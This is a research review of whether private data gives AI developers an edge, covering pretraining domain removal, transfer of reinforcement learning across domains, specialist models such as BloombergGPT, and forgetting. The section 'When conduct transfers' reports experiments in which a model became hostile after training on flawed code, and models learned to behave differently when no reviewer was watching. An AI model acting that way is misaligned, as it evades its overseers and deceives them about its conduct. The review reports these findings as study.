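Both models trained on the same number of tokens, and the one with the extended collection scored 6.73% higher on average across many different tasks. The publishers' archive therefore gave a broad advantage within Norwegian. But the advantage nearly vanished when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an open model pretrained mainly on English, instead of from scratch. Either Mistral had already learned from so much text that more added little, or its undisclosed training data overlapped with the Norwegian archive. In both cases, a developer with a well-trained general model would gain much less from the archive than one training from scratch.

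The researchers then trained the base model further on parts of the archive. Newspapers raised the average score by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%. Nonfiction and newspapers together raised it by 6.52%, barely more than newspapers alone. The model trained on fiction, however, produced more varied prose.

These figures are less solid than the comparison of the two collections. The further training made each run about 16% longer than the base model's, and no model received the same extra training on ordinary text, so some of the gain from newspapers may come from more training. The fiction collection was also less than half the size of the nonfiction one. With the same number of training steps, the model would have trained on each novel more than twice as often as each nonfiction book, and models learn less from repeated text. The tests did not cover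 creative writing or understanding of plot, where fiction would be most likely to help.

*Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models that continued training on a corpus without Books3, a large set of copyrighted books, were worse at predicting text than models whose corpus included it. The paper attributes this to the quality of professional writing. But the paper is about handling very long inputs, and books are among the few sources of long, coherent text, so their length may matter as much as their quality.

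### What an unchanged score can hide

An unchanged general score is unsurprising when the removed domain is tiny. Marosi and Antal removed astronomy, the programming language Rust and Chinese text, which together made up less than 1% of their data. Medicine is a better test because it accounted for 18% of Rathi and Radford's pages, not far below the 25% share of code that worked best in Aryabumi and colleagues' experiment. Yet removing medicine did little to other subjects, whereas models without code are worse at arithmetic and somewhat worse at reasoning in ordinary language, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

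But the contrast with code is less clear than it looks, because the language experiments rule out a large general contribution from medicine or hazardous biology, but not one as modest as code's contribution to ordinary reasoning. The 3.4% that code added to ordinary-language reasoning in the code experiment would be only 1.5 points on an MMLU score of 45%, and O'Brien and colleagues' models differed by more than that for no clear reason.

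A domain can also teach skills that other documents teach equally well. Marosi and Antal trained chess models on games in which no check ever occurred, then showed them positions with a check. These models ranked the player's move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, against 68% to 71% for models trained on all games. They had learned to judge moves from games without checks, and mainly lacked the rule that a player must escape from check. In an experiment with text, a 7-billion-parameter model that saw only 3% of the usual Rust documents predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. Once it was trained on the full data, it closed half the gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. Most of what a model needs to learn Rust is evidently available elsewhere, presumably in other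 programming languages.

Despite this redundancy, the removal test is still valid for someone deciding whether to buy an archive, who needs to know what it would add to the data they already have. But the answer depends on the rest of the mixture. If two domains overlap, removing either one could do little harm because the other contains much of the same information, while removing both could still hurt performance. Rathi and Radford did not test removing medicine and biology together. A developer in a country with little open scientific text might therefore gain more from a medical archive than these experiments suggest.

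It is also uncertain whether the results hold for much larger models. Rathi and Radford suspect that a sufficiently capable model might learn a removed subject from the few examples that slip through the filter, which would reverse the trend towards larger losses. Removal may also reduce general performance more when a developer has no fresh text to replace what was removed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that with plenty of compute and limited data, models did best with no filtering at all, even of text that developers usually discard as junk. Those filters select for quality and not subject, but the finding suggests that a large model may not be able to spare 8% or 18% of its documents as easily as a small one.

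Finally, the choice of domains and tests favours a finding of no general loss. Safety researchers look for knowledge they can remove without harming other abilities, so they seldom choose a domain that they expect other subjects to depend on. Their general tests mostly measure factual knowledge, common sense and comprehension of short passages. Medical case reports, for example, contain many inferences from incomplete evidence, and a model trained without them might be worse at diagnosing a faulty engine, but none of these experiments tested for that kind of loss.

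## Whether reinforcement learning in one domain helps in others

Researchers can measure what a domain contributes to pretraining by adding or removing its documents, but much new private data now reaches models as reinforcement learning tasks. A hospital, for example, would supply problems from its own work and a way to check the solutions. Developers hope that practice on some tasks will improve performance on all of them. If it does, an organisation with unusual tasks could gain a broad advantage.

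To train models to use software, developers build tasks into environments, which define what the model can do, what it can observe and what feedback it gets (Agentic AI Foundation, *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv*, 2026). One environment used in *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, simulates a music-streaming service. The model has about 35 tools for reading and changing a database, and a typical task is to make a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. When the model stops, a program checks the database.

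### The market for tasks

Mercor, which hires professionals to write tasks and grade answers for AI developers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from developers of large general models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts, and lawyers can earn $400 an hour, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026). In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which makes training environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Bespoke Labs, which also builds environments, raised $40 million the same month (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

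These purchases are weak evidence against broad transfer. If practice on mathematics made a model good at legal work, developers would have less reason to pay lawyers. The spending fits what Epoch AI calls a contingent world, in which developers pay for each ability separately. But they may be paying only for the last small gains in legal skill and getting the rest from other training at no extra cost.

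Tasks bought from a vendor are also hard to keep exclusive. Mercor sells to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate relayed by EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. That figure covers much more than environments. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the clearest picture of valuable work is inside companies. If so, a company's record of how its staff do their jobs is harder for rivals to buy than a set of legal questions.

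### Training on one domain and testing on others

In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 100 programs that each generate unlimited puzzles of one type and check the answers. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on one category of puzzle and tested them on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy on algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and on geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised algebra accuracy by 21.8 points. Accuracy rose in 13 of the 16 reported pairings and fell slightly in the other three, for an average gain of 9.7 points across all 16.

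The gain from games is odd, because the same kind of training raised accuracy on an unfamiliar game from zero to only 3.3%. A model that has barely learned to play games is unlikely to have become better at algebra by using that skill. It may have learned how to take this sort of test, for example by working through the problem first and putting the answer in the required place. The training did include a small reward for correct formatting.

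Gains were also less consistent on outside tests. After training on the mathematical puzzles, two models each improved on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, by 0.5 points, less than the margin of error. On the harder MATH problems, one model improved by 9.7 points and the other by 1.1.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used more realistic tasks and larger models. They trained copies of pretrained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 examples from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program does) and questions about tables. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved whichever domain the model was trained on. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model was trained on that domain. Within mathematics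 and code, training on other domains raised scores much more on easy benchmarks than on hard ones.

The researchers suggest that pretraining explains the difference. It had included much mathematics, code and science, so almost any further training could bring out ability in those areas, whereas it had included few logic grids. The pattern held at both model sizes, but the experiment did not vary pretraining, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

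Cheng and colleagues found that training mainly on difficult mathematics problems, rather than on all their problems, raised accuracy on a hard competition exam from 15.8% to 21.7%. But it lowered accuracy on HumanEval, the test of short Python functions, from 82.3% to 73.1%. A developer who buys very difficult specialist tasks for training may therefore weaken the model's other abilities.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 released models with the models they were built from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code, law, medicine, finance and fact-checking. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.87 points inside the training domain and lowered it by 3.19 points outside it.

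The results behind those averages vary widely. Three models that lost 23 to 28 points account for the entire average loss outside the training domain. The other 15 gained 1.3 points on average, mostly because one of them gained 24. Eight of the 18 also got worse in the domain they were trained on, so the sample includes several training runs that did not work well.

Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each in mathematics, code or knowledge-heavy subjects. None improved significantly on the other two domains combined. Mathematics training raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points and lowered scores on the other two domains by 1.8. It did improve code scores when these were considered separately, and knowledge training improved mathematics scores but lowered knowledge scores. When they repeated the mathematics training on a different model,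 Llama 3.2 3B, scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, a small but statistically significant gain.

Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues began with pretrained models that had had no reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues' main model had already been distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, so it had less room for general improvement. The Llama model had been trained to follow instructions but had not been distilled, and it gained more both inside and outside mathematics. A leading developer's model has already had extensive reinforcement learning, so the results from Hu and colleagues' main model are probably the better guide to what training in one more domain would add.

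### Transfer that depends on direction and order

In *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter pretrained model practised 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first step of training to the last:

| Training domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
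| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little for logic. The order of training also mattered. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3% on mathematics and 40.8% on science. In the reverse order, it scored 77.8% on mathematics and 25.4% on science, which is about what guessing would score on a four-choice test. The average score across mathematics, science and logic was 70.0% for the best order, 56.3% for the worst and 71.9% when Yang and colleagues mixed all three. They propose no mechanism for these results. On this evidence, the safest choice for a developer with a new private set of tasks is to mix them with the old ones.

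Yang and colleagues' untrained model began at about 40% on the mathematics test, but Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, measured the same model at 71.6% on the same test. On the science test, Yang and colleagues' model began at about 10%, well below guessing. It must often have failed to give an answer that the checker could read, so a good part of the apparent transfer, including the large gains in the mathematics column, was probably the model learning to finish its answers in the right form.

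### Habits, procedures and knowledge

Reinforcement learning in one domain could help in others by teaching a model habits (such as checking an answer or using a tool), procedures for reasoning through a kind of problem, or knowledge of a subject. The evidence is strongest for habits.

In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write and run Python programs while solving mathematics problems. They then tested it on web questions from subjects such as physics, biology and business. The original instruction-tuned model scored 60.4% without the tool. With the tool but no further training, it scored 52.3%, and after the mathematics training it scored 73.6%. On a test of graduate-level science, where knowledge matters more, the trained model beat the original by only 3.2 points. Chen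 and colleagues conclude that the model had learned when and how to use the tool, which is useful in any subject that involves calculation.

Reinforcement learning lengthens a model's reasoning in some domains but not others. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, answers became longer during training on mathematics and science, became shorter on code, logic and tables, and stayed about the same length on simulation.

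There is also some evidence that procedures transfer. Yin and colleagues sorted their model's mistakes on the mathematics test into reasoning errors and format errors. Before training, reasoning errors affected 26.6% of answers and format errors only 1.8%. After training on mathematics, mixed web questions or ordinary chat, reasoning errors fell to between 19.6% and 21.6%. Reasoning did improve, but by much less than the 18 to 26 points Yang and colleagues found.

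Some procedures, however, need direct practice. Cheng and colleagues tested three 7-billion-parameter models on a logic puzzle about matching people to houses from a list of clues. Other groups had trained these models on mathematics or on mostly scientific questions, and all three scored 1% or less. The model that Cheng and colleagues had trained on all six domains, including that puzzle, scored 39.4%.

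Cheng and colleagues also tested whether practice adds an ability or makes the model use one it already has. They gave models many attempts at each problem in a hard mathematics exam and counted a success if any attempt was right. At 64 attempts, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model had caught up with the trained one, so training had mostly made correct answers more frequent. The trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its untrained version at every number of attempts, and on the house puzzle, training extended what both sizes could solve. Practice in an unfamiliar domain can therefore teach something new, but the gains from such practice were the narrowest.

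The evidence for transfer is weakest in subjects that depend on knowledge, such as law and medicine. Across the released models that Hu and colleagues tested, training on mathematics, code or both raised mathematics scores by 11.1 points and code scores by 5.8, but lowered scores on knowledge subjects by 0.3. This is unsurprising, because a reward indicates whether an answer was right but does not supply the fact the model lacked. Training on one knowledge subject did not help much with others either. One model trained on finance got worse at medicine, law and fact-checking, but its medical scores were below 4% both before and after training. That is far below chance and probably reflects unreadable answers.

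### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Most of these studies use tasks with one right answer. Yin and colleagues asked how practice on such tasks affects open-ended work, and the reverse. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts at a time and varied both the type of prompt and the method of scoring. Either a program or small model compared the answer with a reference, or a reward model, which had learned from a large collection of human preferences, graded the whole response. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in mathematics and programming, and the rate at which an AI judge preferred the model's replies in conversation:

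| Training prompts | Scoring | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Reference answer | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Web questions | Reference answer | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

For mathematics and programming, it hardly mattered what the model trained on, and about 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain. The gain is broad but offers little competitive advantage, because a competitor could get it from almost any public set of prompts. For conversation, the model did best when trained on open-ended prompts with a reward model. A model trained on 46 times as many web questions with reference answers scored only 30.3. The difference persisted on a second test that discounted length and formatting.

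Open-ended practice therefore helped with checkable tasks much more than checkable practice helped with open-ended ones. This suggests that a private collection of expert judgements about what makes a good report or plan could be more valuable than a collection of questions with answers. But the reward model was trained on broad data, so the experiment doesn't show that judgements from one profession would work as well. The models were also small, and results from chat prompts may not carry over to work such as legal strategy.

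Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, partly because expert reviewers rejected research papers that leading AI agents wrote in an experiment. We would expect such a gap if training on verifiable tasks transferred poorly to work that needs judgement. But research papers are also longer and messier than most benchmark tasks, so the rejections don't isolate the effect of training. Small ambiguities can also lower performance on verifiable tasks. In a calendar environment described by the Agentic AI Foundation, the success rate was about 90% when instructions gave each calendar's exact identifier and about 40% when they described it in ordinary language.

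### The case for broader transfer

Researchers who expect broad gains mostly argue that developers have trained on too few kinds of task. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that adding tasks within one environment teaches a model that environment's rules, while training across many environments with different rules teaches it to adapt. *Rufus-Air* gives this view some support. Its training used about 2,000 tasks, filtered from 10,000 that covered 1,000 synthetic environments, and raised scores on two outside tests of tool use by 7.8 and 9.8 points. Scores on mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following held steady or rose slightly.

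*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) reports that training a model on generated problems with hidden rules helped less on problems that were less like the training ones. The model's average score rose by 0.56 on new problems from familiar families and by 0.63 on unfamiliar families of a similar kind, but by only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups that called for a different kind of decision or limited the model's chances to experiment. The model also did better on outside tests, including running a simulated shop, where it earned 3.4 times as much as before training. That comparison is based on five runs of each version, and the untrained version went bankrupt in one of its runs.

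Training in a single environment helps less. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents* (2026) found that it raised scores in unseen environments by an average of 3.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 3.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter one, though scores fell in some cases. *Gym-V* (2026) found that training on broad categories of visual tasks improved performance on other tasks, while training on narrow categories could reduce it. In multi-turn games, the model seldom improved much outside the game it had trained on, apparently because early mistakes compound.

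Training domains also differ in how much they help others. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) therefore proposes choosing the next training domain partly by whether its parameter updates point in the same direction as those from other domains. If they do, a training step that helps one domain should help the others. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports more favorable results, with little interference between domains and mutual gains among those that involve a lot of reasoning.

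These results suggest that whoever can assemble the most varied set of tasks has an advantage. An organisation with a single large archive could turn it into thousands of tasks, but those tasks would probably share the same few tools and rules. The tasks in *Rufus-Air* were synthetic, so a developer without private data could build a similarly varied set.

### When conduct transfers

Training can change how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and the answers did not mention. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples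 asked for flawed code for a security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not the cause, and the model seems to have learned something more general about how to treat the user.

That experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning can have similar effects. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) trained models in three simulated workplaces where a file showed whether a reviewer was present, and strengthened their tendency to behave differently when nobody was watching. The tendency carried over from each workplace to the other two. It also appeared when the information about the reviewer was in a different file or in a single sentence of the model's instructions. The three workplaces had a similar structure, so the result is weaker evidence of broad change than the programming experiment.

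Changes in behaviour may spread more easily than gains in ability because they require no new skill. GPT-4o could already write both safe and unsafe code, and training only had to change which it wrote. The same may be true of the mathematics gains that disappeared when the untrained model had 64 attempts. A company that trains a model on its own sales conversations might get only a narrow gain in skill but a broad change in behaviour that tests of selling would not detect.

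## Specialist models built on private data

Most experiments on transfer use public data, so they leave out the commercially important case of a company with an archive that its rivals lack. Bloomberg, the financial data and news company, used such an archive to train a model in 2023. Within months, outsiders could compare it with a much stronger general model, and researchers have since run similar comparisons in medicine.

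### BloombergGPT

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model that Bloomberg pretrained from scratch. The company's tasks were varied enough to need a general model but mostly financial, so the developers mixed general and financial data about equally. They assembled 709 billion tokens, 51% from financial documents dated 2007 to 2022 and the rest from public collections, and trained on 569 billion of them.

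A competitor with a good web crawler could have assembled most of the financial half of the corpus. About 82% of that half was web pages Bloomberg collected from sites with financial content, and much of the remainder was news from other publishers, press releases and company filings, which came mostly from a public database. Bloomberg's own news and analysis made up 0.7% of the whole corpus, about 5 billion tokens.

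Wu and colleagues reported that the model beat existing models on financial tasks by wide margins and did about as well on general ones. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) then compared its published scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-4. The table also gives the best score among three older general models (GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM, with 20 to 176 billion parameters) and that of a small model trained for each task. The last row is the percentage of correct answers, and the others are F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both wrong and missed labels.

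| Task | BloombergGPT | Best older general model | GPT-4 | Small task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of financial news | 51 | 50 | 86 | 84 |
| Tone towards a particular subject | 75.1 | 53.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 82.2 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 61.0 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Questions on financial reports, in conversation | 43.4 | 36.3 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

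BloombergGPT had a large lead over the older models on one task, a moderate lead on another, and little or no lead on the other three. None of those models was trained the same way as BloombergGPT but without the financial data, so even the large lead may partly reflect other differences in training.

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, by the widest margins on judging the tone of news and answering questions that require calculation from financial tables. BloombergGPT was better at finding names, but so was GPT-NeoX, which had no special financial training, so Bloomberg's data probably doesn't explain that result. The small models beat GPT-4 on headlines and names. They also beat it at identifying how two entities in a company filing are related (56.3 against 46.9), a task BloombergGPT was not tested on. The best model at finding names was an old statistical method trained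 on agreements similar to those in the test, and its score fell from 82.7 to 17.2 when it was trained on general text instead.

Li and colleagues' comparison is a little unfair to Bloomberg. OpenAI had tuned GPT-4 on human feedback and has not disclosed its training data, which may have included some of these public test questions. The comparison also leaves out Bloomberg's internal tests, which the company considers closer to its real work. But an owner of private data needs to know whether the data can make up for a general model being a generation ahead, and on these public tests it mostly could not.

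### Specialists against general models in 2026

Several newer comparisons in medicine have had mixed results. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared a general Llama model with 8 billion parameters to a version that other developers had fine-tuned on medical text. The general model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1% on multiple-choice questions about the meaning of terms in patient records, a difference within the margin of error. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1% on deciding whether a word was jargon in its context, where guessing would give 50%.

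The medical model tended to treat any term in a clinical note as specialised, and it was overconfident. Of the 368 words that it alone misjudged, 367 were ordinary words that it labelled as jargon. Keng and Sun also measured how much each internal component contributed to correct answers, and found that mostly the same components mattered in both models. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the model more likely to label words as jargon without reorganising its knowledge. The study compared only one pair of models, and better fine-tuning might have helped.

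A German experiment was more favourable to specialists. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of three general models on 5.1 billion words of German medical text, then merged each with its original version. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 59.1% to 65.3% on four medical tests, closing about half the gap to a general 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, which scored 71.9%. The adapted Qwen model almost matched the larger one on anatomy but was still 14.6 points behind on translated medical exams. When another AI model compared written answers, Qwen's win rate against the larger model rose about 3.5-fold.

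None of the German data was private. Doll and colleagues used a classifier to pick out 7.3 million medical documents from a public web collection of 428 million, and anyone else could do the same, including the developer of the larger model. When Doll and colleagues adapted the larger model in the same way, it improved from 71.9% to 74.9%.

*MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on difficult hospital cases with scans, laboratory results and other evidence, asking them to pick the final diagnosis from a list. The three medical models scored between 28% and 38% overall, and the five leading commercial models between 55% and 63%. In cardiology and respiratory medicine, however, the medical models averaged 64.1%, compared with 60.0% for the commercial models and 46.2% for open general models about ten times the size of the medical ones. The researchers suggest that medical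 training teaches links between test results and physiology that matter most in these fields.

That lead is weak evidence. The three percentages are consistent with a group as small as 13 cases, in which 4.1 points would be about half a case per model. The lead was also the most favourable result among eight specialties, and with so few cases, a lead in one of them could easily arise by chance.

The same results show that a specialist's advantage can disappear quickly. Two of the medical models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu, scored 37.8% and 36.5%, better than the 33.4% of the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that both started from. But Qwen's next general model of about that size scored 39.2% with no specialist training.

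### Forgetting

Fine-tuning, like continued pretraining on narrow text, can damage a model's other abilities because it adjusts parameters the model also uses for other tasks, solely to reduce the loss on the new examples. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026), in *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, fine-tuned two general models with 8 billion parameters on 393,000 examples each from law and biomedicine. The Llama model's average score on ten general tasks fell from 67.8 to 51.6. Its scores also fell in the two domains it was trained on, from 66.2 to 50.7 in biomedicine and from 60.3 to 53.9 in law. Within the legal average, its score on a test about the holdings of court cases rose from 52.3 to 76.1, while its score on general legal knowledge fell from 68.0 to 46.0.

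A Qwen model lost far less on the same data, falling from 68.0 to 65.0 on the general tasks. So plain fine-tuning can cause the large drop in a particular model, but other models may avoid most of it.

Cao and colleagues avoided the damage in both by adding parts to the model instead of overwriting it. They copied some of its layers once for each domain and trained a small router to send each input to the appropriate copy. Training on legal data then changed only the legal copy and the router. The Llama model's averages rose to 68.8 on general tasks, 68.4 in biomedicine and 69.0 in law. Each added domain takes up more memory, and the gains in law and biomedicine still carried over little to general tasks, where the score rose by only one point.

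### How much forgetting is avoidable

Forgetting depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Lin, Wang and colleagues argue in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) that earlier studies found severe damage partly because they used high learning rates. They fine-tuned models on medical calculations from patient notes and on matching shoppers' searches to products. A learning rate of one millionth, a fifth to a twentieth of the rates in many earlier studies, preserved most of the models' ability in mathematics, programming and following instructions. The models usually performed about as well on the new task as they did with higher rates.

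They support this with an upper bound on the damage to general performance:

damage ≤ k₁·Δ + k₂·Δ²·λ

Δ is the improvement on the new domain, λ measures the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, so the bound doesn't guarantee learning without any loss. Consistent with this, no method Lin and colleagues tried removed the trade-off entirely. Their method gives less weight to words the model predicts poorly. In the medical task, it raised the average general score from 69.2% to 71.7% but lowered the medical score from 53.4% to 50.1%.

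*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found that choosing training settings only for performance on the new task can cause much of the damage to earlier abilities. In a test of using software tools, one choice of learning rate and batch size gave up 1.03 points on the new task but kept 9.27 more points on a set of earlier abilities. With science questions, the settings best for science alone gained an extra 2.2 points there but lost an extra 7.1 elsewhere.

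Law was harder. The best compromise gained 23.3 points on American bar exam questions but lost 9.9 on the general tests. When Joshi and colleagues limited the general loss to 3 points, ordinary fine-tuning gained only 7.3, while a method in which the model learns from its own attempts, guided by a copy that can see the right answer, gained 18.5. Most of the general losses were in tasks where the model had to write something, such as code or a solution, and multiple-choice scores fell less. Some of the apparent loss may therefore be due to format, as Harmon and colleagues found with specialised Qwen models.

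A smaller learning rate doesn't always help. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to reason from worked examples, its score for following instructions fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the larger learning rate and to 40.5% at the smaller one. This doesn't directly conflict with the result from Lin and colleagues, because the smaller rate was still ten times the one they recommend and the model had no prior instruction training to protect.

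Developers can also combine the specialised model with the original. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that the combined model kept its general knowledge and beat the fine-tuned model in its own domain. In Lin and colleagues' medical task, however, averaging the two models' parameters protected general ability but cut the medical score to 19.8%. In the German experiment, merging partly restored the ability to follow instructions but caused some language mixing and longer answers. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training and concluded that merging doesn't reliably prevent forgetting.

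### Mixing a scarce archive into pretraining

A private archive is usually small, so its owner must decide when to use it in training and how often to repeat it. Fine-tuning on the archive alone after pretraining takes little compute, but the model soon starts memorising it. The owner can instead spread the archive thinly through the general pretraining text and then fine-tune as usual.

Researchers tested both routes on models with one billion parameters, using 200 billion tokens of pretraining and three archives of 300 million tokens each, on chemistry, mathematical proofs and written music. The archive made up 0% to 5% of the pretraining data, and every model then had the same fine-tuning. Mixing the archive into pretraining lowered the final loss on unseen documents by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These differences are small, but for music, a model without early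 mixing needed 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to reach the same loss. For proofs, a one-billion-parameter model with early mixing beat a 3-billion-parameter model without it, but for chemistry, early mixing closed only 23% of the gap between those sizes.

The gain was largest where the archive least resembled the web. The mixed models also forgot less general text during fine-tuning, because they started closer to the target and needed less adjustment. Adding general text back during fine-tuning, a common remedy for forgetting, did not make up for leaving the archive out of pretraining.

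The owner of a private archive who wants it mixed in early must either pay for pretraining, as Bloomberg did, or hand the data to a developer who is already pretraining a model. A hospital group that fine-tunes an open model keeps its records in house but gives up the benefit of mixing them in early.

The researchers also fitted a law for the loss on unseen documents from the archive during pretraining:

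L = A·T^b + C + G·T^g

T is the number of pretraining tokens. The first two terms are the loss on the archive documents used in training, which falls as T grows because b is negative. The last term is the gap in loss between those documents and unseen ones, which measures memorisation and grows because g is positive. Except for A, the constants change with the archive's share of the mixture. With a larger share, the model learns the domain faster but the gap widens faster, so the best share is smaller for longer runs. From runs with shares of up to 5%, the law correctly predicted that a 10% share would begin to overfit after about 70 billion tokens.

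Very small archives need different treatment. With 30 million tokens and a long pretraining run, adding the archive only in the last tenth of the run worked better. With 3 million tokens, the model overfitted even then.

### How often to repeat it

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied how often scarce data can be repeated when it is mixed with plentiful general text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* covers more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters and scarce data that included German text, mathematical web pages and scientific papers. When all the training data is scarce, a common rule is to repeat it no more than about four times. Sedova and colleagues found that the scarce part of a mixture could usefully appear 15 to 20 times. The fresh general text acts as a regulariser, discouraging the model from memorising the repeated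 part.

Their law counts the effective amount of data, giving less credit to each repetition:

D_eff = (1 − h)·D + τ·U·(1 + R·(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R)))

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γ·h

D is the total number of training tokens, h the archive's share of them and U the number of different tokens in the archive, so each archive token appears r = h·D/U times. The constant τ is the value of an archive token relative to a general one, and R sets how soon repetition stops helping. The last term in the second line penalizes relying too heavily on the archive. If R were 10, for example, 5 passes through the archive would be worth 4.3 first passes, 20 would be worth 9.5, and no number of passes could be worth more than 11 first passes. General text has no such ceiling, so it keeps adding to the effective data.

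This law is a rough guide. It predicted the later part of each run well for German and mathematics but was less accurate for a model larger than any used to fit it. Following its recommended mixture would typically waste about 26% of the training tokens relative to the best mixture, compared with 88% for a law that ignored repetition. All the models were very small by current standards, and the larger ones overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss.

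The two sets of experiments agree fairly well. In the music experiment, a 200-billion-token run worked best when the archive made up 2% to 5% of the tokens, which meant repeating it about 13 to 33 times. BloombergGPT trained on less than its full corpus, so most of Bloomberg's own writing appeared in training at most about once. With twenty passes, that writing would have made up roughly a sixth of the run, and the model might have been more distinctive.

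Sedova and colleagues also found that adding similar but slightly worse data can be better than repeating the best data. After 30 billion tokens, a model whose scarce data was the top 10% of web pages by quality had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%. The owner of a small legal archive might therefore benefit from adding public court rulings before repeating their own documents many more times.

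### Which gains last

The clearest lasting advantage of a specialist model is access to facts that appear nowhere in public data. A larger general model can't learn a company's customers or repair history from text it has never seen. The transfer gap measures the part of the loss that comes from these missing facts. But facts go out of date. BloombergGPT's financial documents ended in July 2022, and the model would have needed regular retraining to keep up with the markets. An owner can often get the same benefit without a specialist model by letting a general model look up the documents when it needs them.

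A specialist model can also keep an advantage on tasks with an unusual format or a fixed set of labels. The small models sorted headlines and found names better than GPT-4, but those scores date from 2023, and newer general models may have caught up. This advantage also takes little data or compute to gain, so a rival that can label a few thousand similar documents can match it.

Low running cost is a more dependable advantage. A small specialist that matches a larger general model on one task costs less per answer. In the music and proof experiments, the researchers estimated that after about a trillion tokens of use, pretraining and running a billion-parameter specialist would cost less than fine-tuning and running a model three times its size. That is a lot of use for a single hospital but not for a large bank or search company. Doll and colleagues add that data protection rules often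 require German hospitals to run models on their own machines, which is much easier with a 7-billion-parameter model than with a large one.

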